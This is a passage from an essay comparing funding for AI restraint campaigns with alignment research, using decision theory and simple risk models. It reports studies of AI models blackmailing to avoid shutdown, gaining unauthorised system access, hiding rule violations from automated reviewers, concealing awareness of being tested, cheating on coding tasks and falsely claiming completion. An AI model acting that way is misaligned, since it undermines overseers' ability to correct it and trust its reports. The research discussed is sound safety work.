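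His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and by some accounts saved over a billion people from starvation. They also include crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, which Katharine McCormick paid for when it was too controversial for most funders. The closest parallel to AI policy is probably the conservative donors who spent heavily on a long-term effort to change American legal thinking, with no way of knowing whether it would succeed.

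Such examples show that hits happen, but not how often. For every McCormick there may have been hundreds of donors whose equally bold ideas came to nothing, and the case for hits-based giving depends on how many. Karnofsky also gave up several ordinary safeguards. He wouldn't require strong evidence, defer to experts, or go to great lengths to avoid funding people in his own social circle, because each of those rules might exclude the best grants. He admitted that outsiders would often think such a funder overconfident and poorly informed, and might be right.

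The comparison with venture capital, which Karnofsky also draws, has another weakness. An investor eventually finds out which companies made money, but someone who funds a campaign for a treaty may never learn whether the treaty would have happened anyway. That makes it hard to get better at picking campaigns.

A venture capitalist also makes many separate bets. If fifty independent projects each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. But fifty grants that all depend on the same treaty, itself with a 5% chance, still have only about a 5% chance of producing any success. This doesn't lower their expected value, but a funder of restraint can't count on a success to make up for the failures, as a venture capitalist can.

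### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

A funder who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimated value will usually expect too much of it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 worthless options, the average disappointment is about two.

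The problem persists even when some options really are better. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the person choosing finds the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 because their simulation had contained an error.

The optimizer's curse leads to worse decisions when some estimates are much less reliable than others, as they are when funders compare a treaty campaign with something more ordinary. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is the overoptimistic estimate and doesn't mean the decision was bad, which is true if all the estimates are equally reliable and the options are otherwise alike.

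In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a funder choosing among 30 imaginary charities, half of them speculative. In both halves, the charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million, but the errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 200 lives for the speculative charities and 50 for the others. A funder who trusted the estimates picked a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A funder who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

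Smith and Winkler propose moving each estimate towards what one would have guessed before studying the project. The corrected value is α × *estimate* + (1 − α) × *prior guess*, where α = 1 / (1 + (*s*/*d*)²), *s* is the standard deviation of the errors and *d* is the standard deviation of the true values. In titotal's model, α is 0.8 for the well-understood charities and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With this correction, the funder picked a well-understood charity 90% of the time and chose correctly between the two types 75% of the time.

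The treaty campaign had an estimated risk reduction of 0.05 points. If the errors in such estimates are twice as spread out as the true values, α in the formula is 0.2. With a prior guess of zero, the corrected estimate is 0.01 points. With the same prior, a better-understood project with an estimate of 0.02 points and an α of 0.8 would have a corrected estimate of 0.016 points, which puts it well ahead of the campaign.

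The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. The true values of long-shot policies may vary more than those of ordinary projects. If they varied as much as the errors, α would be 0.5, the campaign would be worth 0.025 points, and it would win again. A prior guess of zero may also be too generous, because campaigns can backfire. With an α of 0.2 and a prior guess of −0.01, the campaign would be worth only 0.002 points.

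In principle, researchers could estimate these quantities by comparing past forecasts with results, and charities can sometimes do this. GiveWell, which recommends charities largely on the basis of trials, multiplies the measured benefit of one treatment for parasitic worms by 0.13 because it doubts the original finding would hold up, though it doesn't apply the formula. Nothing comparable exists for AI treaties. titotal warns that a clumsy correction adds its own errors, and that correcting twice for the same doubt goes too far. Still, an uncorrected estimate for a long-shot policy is almost certainly too high if the funder chose the policy because of that estimate.

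### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

An 80% discount makes little difference if the benefit is large enough. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom called Pascal's mugging, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something much better tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer. If Pascal sees a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can deliver 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, the offer has an expected value of 100 extra days. Someone who maximises expected value has to hand over the wallet, which Bostrom meant as a sign that something had gone wrong.

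*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defends the view that for any modest, certain good and any nonzero chance, however tiny, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Wilkinson calls this view fanaticism and argues that the alternatives are worse. His example is a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain and spending it on research with an absurdly small chance of producing an endless number of blissful lives in the far future.

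Few people believe this when they first hear it. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small chances are unreliable, and cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. This is a good reason not to treat a treaty's small chance of success as zero. It supports fanaticism less strongly, because people who misjudge 1% may still be right about one in a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros).

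A better argument for fanaticism proceeds by small steps. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. That seems a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting any of them is less than one in 10²¹, and the person dies that night.

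The argument needs two premises. One is that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The other is that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Anyone who accepts both has to prefer the hopeless ticket to a certain year of life. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that imply this preference "reckless", and theories under which the first premise is false "timid". The third option is to reject the second premise, which they don't find attractive either.

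The natural way to be timid is to cap value, so that beyond some point extra years or lives add almost nothing. This stops the devil, but it also makes the value of a billion extra lives depend on how close the world already is to the cap, and so on how many good lives there have been. A donor deciding whether to fund a treaty might then need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Other philosophers have challenged this argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. He adds that people who reject fanaticism must either change their ranking of two gambles when every prize grows by the same factor, or let absurdly small differences in probability decide the matter.

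Reckless theories also have implausible implications. Beckstead and Thomas show that these theories rank any chance of an infinite reward above any finite good, however certain, so in principle the smallest chance of heaven would outweigh everything else. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel declines to choose between recklessness and its alternatives. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he argues that people can stop using decision theory where it gives bad results, as they managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for someone facing a mugger, but it is less useful to a funder, who needs to know where decision theory stops working.

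### Ignoring tiny chances

Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* reports that he suggests a threshold of one in two quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people can choose different ones. Part of his reasoning is that each of us lives only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a one in two quadrillion chance to come up.

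Wilkinson answers that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that so many people are making such decisions that the gambles average out across everyone. The averaging works across many unrelated causes but not for a single treaty, because a million donors to that treaty are all betting on one event.

Any threshold also requires a decision about what counts as one outcome. In a lottery with 10 quadrillion tickets, each of which wins a different prize worth about $1 million, the probability of winning any given prize is below Monton's threshold. Someone who ignored each prize for that reason would pay nothing for a ticket that is certain to win. The obvious solution is to group similar prizes, but *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that a rule for separating the harmless cases from the suspicious ones may reintroduce fanaticism.

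### Wanting to make a difference

Many people who reject fanaticism have the more modest worry that they will spend their money or careers on something that will probably make no difference. The philosopher Hilary Greaves told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that anyone who feels this way should avoid work on extinction risk. Humanity will either survive or not, and one person's contribution has a minuscule chance of deciding which.

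*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that this preference conflicts with real benevolence, which is a desire for the world to be better. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether ten people live or die. They live if it lands heads. A donor can change the arrangement so that heads saves no one and tails saves eleven people. This would make the world better off, since a 50% chance of saving eleven people is better than a 50% chance of saving ten. But the donor's own effect will be either eleven lives saved or ten lives lost, so a donor who dislikes that kind of risk will refuse.

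Preferences like this can also be self-defeating when many people share them. Suppose the treaty campaign costs $50 million and 50,000 people could each give $1,000. Together they would raise the treaty's chance by half a percentage point, or one in 10 million per donor. If they all insist that their own $1,000 be likely to produce a result, the campaign never happens, even if every one of them would have been glad to see it funded.

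By contrast, someone who is cautious about the state of the world especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes, no matter who prevents them. This gives them an extra reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, much as a cautious homeowner has an extra reason to buy fire insurance. But wanting to make a visible difference also has benefits. It keeps people motivated, and it protects them from spending decades on a project whose supporters can always say that it might have worked.

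### Whether restraint belongs with these cases

Serious restraint is far more likely than the payoff in Pascal's mugging. The Swift Centre panel gave a 19% chance of a one-year delay from deliberate pacing, and even a much stricter policy might have a chance of a few per cent. A 3% chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth taking seriously, just as a 3% chance of a house fire is.

The $1,000 donor in the example has only a 1 in 10 million chance of making the treaty happen, about the same as a Colorado voter's chance of deciding the 2008 election. That is still 200 million times Monton's threshold. According to an online *Summary* of her work, Petra Kosonen rejects the argument that people should ignore extinction risk because their own effect on it is so tiny. She rejects it even for people who discount small probabilities.

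The case for the donation doesn't require astronomical numbers of future people either. If the treaty would cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by 10 percentage points, the $1,000 saves 80 lives on average, or one for every $12.50. Wilkinson cites a 2019 GiveWell estimate that malaria nets save a child's life for about $3,700. The donation looks about 300 times as good, and a result like that should make a donor think of the optimizer's curse. Multiplying the estimated number of lives saved by 0.2 raises the cost only to $62.50 a life. If the campaign were also a hundred times less effective than its supporters believed, the cost would be $6,250 a life, and the nets would be better.

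The campaign's estimated value therefore depends on the claim that $50 million raises the odds of success by half a percentage point. That number is invented, and real campaigners would struggle to defend theirs. The evidence for a small probability matters more than its size. The voter's odds are just as small, but they are based on polls and past elections, whereas Pascal has no evidence for his estimate of the mugger's honesty. A treaty campaign falls in between, since there is plenty of evidence that campaigns sometimes change policy but almost none about this one.

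Greaves and MacAskill compare acting on a small chance of preventing disaster to wearing a seatbelt, which is very unlikely to save anyone's life on any one journey. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that seatbelts are sensible but denies that they justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a huge payoff. A driver gives up almost nothing to wear a seatbelt, and doing so on every trip substantially reduces the overall risk, whereas spending a whole career on a treaty is a large sacrifice that can't be repeated.

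Campaigners can get better evidence by looking for smaller changes along the way, such as whether officials have read their draft, whether legislators have copied a clause from it, or whether a government that refused to discuss verification has begun to fund research on it. None of these proves that a treaty has become more likely, and supporters will be tempted to count every meeting as progress. But if several years of work produce none of these changes, campaigners should sharply lower the half-point estimate.

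Some people also have far more influence than the average donor. A philanthropist who paid for the whole $50 million campaign would have a 1 in 200 chance of making the treaty happen, if the estimate were right. A president's trusted adviser might have a better chance without spending anything. The puzzles about tiny probabilities hardly arise for such people, but they still face the ordinary difficulty of estimating their influence.

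## What safety research can be expected to achieve

Safety research doesn't need a treaty, but it can fail at just as many steps. A project lowers the risk of loss of control only if the researchers find something, the finding works on AI systems far more capable than the ones they studied, developers use it, and it is ready before those systems are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 30% chance of finding a promising method. If it finds one, the method has a 30% chance of working on far stronger systems, a 60% chance of being adopted by the leading developers, and a 50% chance of being ready in time. The chance of all four is 2.7%. If success would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, the project is a long shot in the same sense as a treaty, with a small chance of a large benefit.

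Plenty of safety research, such as fixing a known fault in next year's chatbot, will probably succeed but may do little about superintelligence. A successful project can also make little difference because someone else would have found the same thing six months later. Its value is then only the benefit of having the result six months early.

Research projects can fail together, just as grants that all depend on one treaty can. If there is a 20% chance that any of today's methods will work on much stronger systems, a hundred projects built on those methods have at most a 20% chance of producing a success between them. The most important thing to learn from recent experiments is therefore whether the methods carry over to stronger systems.

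### Training that carries over

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They used three "honeypots", tests that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and measured how often it took that option. The unethical options were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

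| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The most encouraging of these results came from training on examples in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This training changed what the AI did when it faced a dilemma itself, and the model also did better on a broader automated audit. Training directly on imitation honeypots improved the honeypot scores without a similar improvement on the audit.

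The quality of the examples mattered a lot. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. In another of their experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

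These results show that alignment training can carry over from one kind of situation to another. They are much weaker evidence about whether it will carry over to far more capable models. Anthropic has used the methods on its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the blackmail tests, but Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

Later models also misbehaved outside the honeypots. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both problems in reports on earlier models, so identifying them had evidently not been enough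 to fix them.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a gloomier summary than Kutasov and colleagues, although he also works at Anthropic. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the most obvious training generalised badly. They found a better kind by trial and error, but they don't fully understand why it works, so it is hard to predict when it will stop working.

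In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a description of how the model should behave, before alignment training. Two models could then go through identical alignment training and come out with different values, depending on which spec the documents described. Li and colleagues used this method to substantially reduce misbehaviour in dilemmas. But their result also means that good behaviour on the training examples doesn't show which values a model will apply elsewhere.

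Even general discussion of AI risk may affect models, because they train on it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* cites experiments by Tice and colleagues in which training on documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse, while training on documents about aligned AI seemed to help.

evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned. Asked to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each reach after long reflection, the author would probably pick Claude's. The same author remains very worried about future models. Anyone who holds both views has to treat good results on today's models as weak evidence about superintelligence.

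### Looking inside the models

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model rather than only what it writes. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey says this has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

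One reason for Anthropic's change is that people may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to them.

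*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model. One turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain useful information about the numbers.

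When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model had recognised that it was being tested but hadn't mentioned it. A model that knows it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use. In a separate benchmark, AI agents were better at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned when they had these tools than when they didn't.

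However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey says such tools now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

The change of direction makes sense if critical AI systems are only a year or two away, because research that needs ten years would finish too late. But if restraint succeeds, turning away from the more ambitious work would be a loss, because a long delay would give that work time to produce results.

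### AI systems as safety researchers

Carlsmith puts so much hope in automating safety research because he thinks human researchers are too few and too slow. AI systems can run in large numbers, work around the clock and cost far less per hour. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that safety research will need such help to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

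The best recent test is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small AI models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, describe it in writing before seeing any results, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. It then received a score and shared what it had learned with the other agents.

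The scoring made it hard for a method to succeed by improving results on only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of the other would score 40%, and a method that made no progress on one of them would score zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

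For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which fits what Kutasov and colleagues found with honeypots.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method overtook the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working the full eight hours the study allowed.

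The comparison makes the agents look better than they are, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had to submit an idea without testing or revising it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of that advantage is luck, an example of the optimizer's curse.

The agents also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some made training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a rule violation from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but could exclude only the cheating they detected.

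### What people would have to trust

Chen and colleagues chose problems where they could use a benchmark to test whether a fix worked. Much of alignment research is harder to judge. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence of safety without intending to deceive.

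In one plan, people first confirm that an AI system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. That system then helps to show that its more capable successor is safe, the successor does the same for the next one, and people gradually hand over more of the research. If each handover has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten in a series are sound is about 60%, assuming that each depends on the one before and nobody corrects a mistake along the way.

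Training may also make mistakes harder to find. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI might choose a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. Models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

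Correct research can still mislead people when they combine it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is secretly misaligned. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model is aligned as if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 33%. Papers written by copies of one AI system are especially likely to have this problem because the copies share the same training.

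In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a mistaken safety assessment for a very powerful AI system might lead to a catastrophe before anyone could correct it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want AI systems to become reliable at these difficult judgements before people depend on them. One approach is to train them on similar problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Another is to break a judgement into smaller parts that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Neither approach yet deals well with evidence that shares hidden assumptions, but researchers can practise on problems where an expert knows the answer and the person checking the AI's work doesn't.

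Safety research takes calendar time, even if AI speeds up part of it. Suppose a project takes 12 months, and AI could do eight months of the work ten times faster but couldn't shorten the four months spent on large training runs, observing how a model behaves in use, and human review. The project would then take 4.8 months, and even infinitely fast AI researchers couldn't get it below four. Automation could also widen the gap between capabilities and safety, because capabilities research is easier to hand to AI when success can be measured quickly and clearly, as it usually can.

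### The size of the field and its returns

Reliable totals for the people and money in safety research are hard to find, but an online review of the field gives estimates for some branches. *Reverse engineering* puts work on decoding models' internal mechanisms at the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff, and *Other interpretability* adds 30 to 60 for less conventional approaches. At least one researcher appears on both lists, so the combined figure of 130 to 260 may count some people twice. For comparison, MIRI's treaty proposal puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000.

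Funding is harder to count than staff. Much of the work on frontier models happens inside AI companies, where the main costs are salaries and chips, so adding up charitable grants would miss a large part of the spending. Larsen and Dean's example company gives a rough idea of the balance. It uses 4% of its compute for safety and other non-capability research and 64% for capability research.

Because the field is small, an extra researcher may still make a large difference. If each doubling of the field produces the same amount of progress, one more researcher adds ten times as much to a field of 200 as to a field of 2,000. Nobody has measured how progress actually varies with the size of the field, though. The relationship may also differ between kinds of work, since new researchers can't help much if they lack access to the most capable models or enough compute.

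The honeypot experiments are a small example of how returns can fall and then recover with a better idea. Nearly tripling the training text cut the misbehaviour rate only from 3% to 1%, but a new kind of example achieved about the same result with a twenty-eighth as much text. If AI agents can now test training methods for $4 an hour, paying people to do this is probably becoming a worse use of money. Designing tests that would expose a false success is harder to automate and may be becoming more valuable.

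### Findings that speed up capabilities

Some safety research makes AI more capable or easier to sell. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to teach AI goals that are hard to specify. The technique also helped turn text predictors into popular chatbots. The system built by Chen and colleagues could likewise be used to make AI more capable, because its code is public and someone could replace its safety benchmarks with tests of coding or mathematics.

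The harm depends on how much sooner the finding brings superintelligence. In the earlier example, where a 20% risk halves every five years, losing a week of preparation adds about 0.05 percentage points to the risk. A project that directly cut the risk by 0.1 points but brought superintelligence forward by a week would keep only half its benefit, and if it brought superintelligence forward by two weeks, almost none would remain.

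The risk that safety research will speed up capability research is a good reason to prefer some projects to others, and perhaps to keep some results private, but it is a weaker argument against the whole field. A test for whether a model is hiding something is unlikely to speed up capability research by much. Companies also already work hard on techniques that make their products more useful, and they would probably have found many of those techniques without help from safety researchers, though a little later.

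### Research that reassures without protecting

A company can also use safety research to justify going ahead when it should wait. Kutasov and colleagues warn of this risk with their own honeypots, because training a model directly on a test can hide the symptoms of misalignment without fixing the underlying problem.

Suppose a new method lowers the true risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%, but tests suggest the risk has fallen to 5%. A developer who would otherwise have waited a year might now go ahead at once. If the risk would have fallen to about 17% during that year, the method has made the world slightly less safe.

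Researchers can reduce this danger by keeping some tests out of training, letting outsiders choose others, and publishing failures. These precautions help most when a company would stop after a bad result. If it would not, the only effect of testing is to speed up development when the results are good.

### Whether people should attempt alignment at all

Yudkowsky and Soares go further, arguing that people at their present level of ability shouldn't try to align superintelligence. They say researchers can practise only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must work the first time on a system that could. They think the field understands AI too poorly to manage that, and that trying mainly encourages companies to keep developing AI.

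Bowkis and colleagues share much of the worry about having no safe way to learn from mistakes, but they propose more research. The evidence from 2026 shows that researchers can correct some faults in current models and predict some effects of training. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of it and still expect the methods to fail on superintelligence.

Carlsmith argues that technical work is worth continuing whether or not restraint succeeds. If restraint fails, the world will have to rely on whatever methods researchers have found by then. If it lasts only a few years, its value will depend largely on what they learn in that time. He doubts that a complete halt could last for decades, and he expects governments to be more willing to adopt restraint if it includes a serious plan for approving safe systems later, which would require alignment research.

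He also points out that human enhancement might only postpone the problem. The enhanced humans would probably have to study real AI systems eventually, and they would face the same questions about which experiments were safe and when to approve a new model. They would be better equipped to answer them but would still benefit from earlier work.

Carlsmith especially wants research on making automated alignment researchers safe. These systems could be much less capable than superintelligence, so aligning them may be feasible even if aligning superintelligence is not. Someone who is 90% sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are right should still give the research a tenth of the value it would have if they were wrong. That could be enough to justify the research, but even modest harm from speeding up capabilities or giving companies false confidence could outweigh it.

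## Restraint and safety research side by side

Restraint gives researchers more time, and research makes that time useful, so a fair comparison needs a model that contains both. Here is a very simple one:

risk = *R*₀ × exp(−*k* × *e* × *T*)

*R*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if nobody did safety research, and *T* is the number of years until someone builds superintelligence. *e* is how much safety research people do each year, and *k* is how effectively that research lowers the risk. (exp is the exponential function, so the risk falls by the same proportion every year.) The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

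Suppose *R*₀ is 30%, *ke* is 0.2 a year and superintelligence is two years away. At that rate the risk halves every three and a half years, so it falls to 20.1% by the time superintelligence arrives.

### How time and research affect each other

In this model, extra years achieve nothing if no research is done, and neither does extra research if no time is left. The table shows the cases between these extremes.

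| Years available | Risk | Further cut from 10% more research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 20.1% | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 11.0% | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 4.1% | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 0.5% | 0.2 points |

More time makes extra research more valuable at first, because the extra researchers have longer to work, but later makes it less valuable, because there is little risk left to remove. The value of a little more research is proportional to *T* × exp(−*keT*), which rises until *keT* reaches 1, at five years in this example, and then falls. Time and research raise each other's value until that point, after which they are substitutes, so having more of one reduces the need for the other.

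If alignment is ten times harder, so that *ke* is 0.02, the change doesn't come for 50 years. Ten per cent more research then cuts the risk by only 0.12 percentage points if superintelligence is two years away, but by 0.98 points if a halt adds 30 years. Even if that halt has a 5% chance, it accounts for nearly a third of the expected value of the research. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may therefore want to fund research partly in case restraint succeeds.

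### What a campaign would have to achieve

In the easier case, 10% more research cuts the risk from 20.1% to 19.3%, about 0.8 percentage points. A five-year delay would cut it to 7.4%, or 12.7 points. To match the research, a campaign for that delay would have to raise its chance of happening by about 6 points. If the campaign raised the chance by half a point, like the treaty campaign in the earlier examples, it would reduce the risk by about a twelfth as much as the research.

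| | Easier alignment (*ke* = 0.2) | Harder alignment (*ke* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cut by 10% more research | 0.79 points | 0.12 points |
| Risk cut by five extra years | 12.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Risk cut by 30 extra years | 20.1 points | 13.0 points |
| Increase in chance needed for a five-year delay | 6 points | 4 points |
| Increase in chance needed for a 30-year halt | 4 points | 0.9 points |

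People who think alignment is very hard often conclude that effort should move from research to restraint. In the model, hard alignment strengthens the case for a long halt far more than for a short delay. Making alignment ten times harder lowers the required increase from 4 points to 0.9 for a 30-year halt, but only from 6 points to 4 for a five-year delay. The change is smaller for the short delay because it helps only through the research done during it, and that research is less effective when alignment is harder.

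The starting risk, *R*₀, does not affect any of these required increases, because it multiplies the benefits of research and restraint equally and so cancels out. Someone who puts the starting risk at 3% should rank the two the same way as someone who puts it at 90%. The starting risk does affect whether either is worth more than work on another problem, and whether restraint is worth the harm it does.

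That harm can matter a lot for a long halt. A background existential risk of 0.1% a year raises the required increase for the 30-year halt in the harder case only slightly, from 0.9 points to 1.1. But with Carlsmith's 0.75% yearly death rate for individuals, the same halt leaves existing people no better off in either case.

The model also assumes that research continues at full speed during a delay. If it ran at half speed, perhaps because the rules also kept safety researchers away from the best models, five extra years would cut the risk by only 7.9 points in the easier case. The campaign would then have to raise the chance of the delay by 10 points. If companies moved enough staff to safety to double the research, the required increase would be about 4.5 points.

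### A more detailed model

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator sets a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and lets any new capability arrive at most 12 months late. To stay under the ceiling, safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. In Gan's main case, each halving takes 2.9 months if the company puts all its compute into safety, so 5.8 halvings take about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so it can take up to 30 with the permitted delay. The company can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

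One way to keep them is to spend the first months entirely on safety and then follow the original development path. The company's compute quadruples in a year, so after a year's wait it needs only an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. Much of the rest can go to safety. At the lowest productivity at which this plan works, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. In Gan's other model, extra safety research without any slowdown lowered it only to 51%. But customers lose much more under this plan. They miss out on 13% of the value of five years of service, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

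A halving every 2.9 months is about 14 times as fast as the easier case above, but it requires all of the company's compute. Gan fitted the 2.9-month figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements and says that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is much less productive than he assumes, meeting the same limit on risk could require years of delay.

### Adding costs

The required increases above don't account for cost. If 10% more research costs $100 million, and a $50 million campaign raises the chance of a five-year delay by one percentage point, then each $100 million cuts the risk by 0.79 points when spent on research and by 0.25 points when spent on campaigning. The next table shows the results when these assumptions are changed one or two at a time.

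| Change to the assumptions | Cut per $100m of research | Cut per $100m of campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 points | 0.25 points |
| The campaign raises the chance by 4 points | 0.79 points | 1.02 points |
| 10% more research costs $400m | 0.20 points | 0.25 points |
| Alignment is ten times harder | 0.12 points | 0.05 points |
| The campaign is for a 30-year halt | 0.79 points | 0.40 points |
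| Alignment is harder and the halt lasts 30 years | 0.12 points | 0.26 points |

Campaigning overtakes safety research if it is four times as effective as first assumed, or if research is four times as expensive. It also does so if alignment is hard and the campaign is for a very long halt, but neither of those conditions is enough alone.

A 30-year halt is a much bigger request than a five-year delay, so the same money would probably raise its chance by less than the last row assumes. But in the harder case, the campaign would match research even if it raised the chance by only 0.44 points.

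Gan finds that the cheapest way for a company to get more compute for safety depends on the share of its chips already used for capability research. If that share is below about 64%, it is cheaper to take compute from customers, and nothing has to slow down, but above 64% it is cheaper to slow capability research. In one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which by Gan's reckoning favours slowing down.

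### The $50 million estimate

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, has published the boldest estimate of what a campaign can achieve. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, puts the group's chance of winning a ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million a year.

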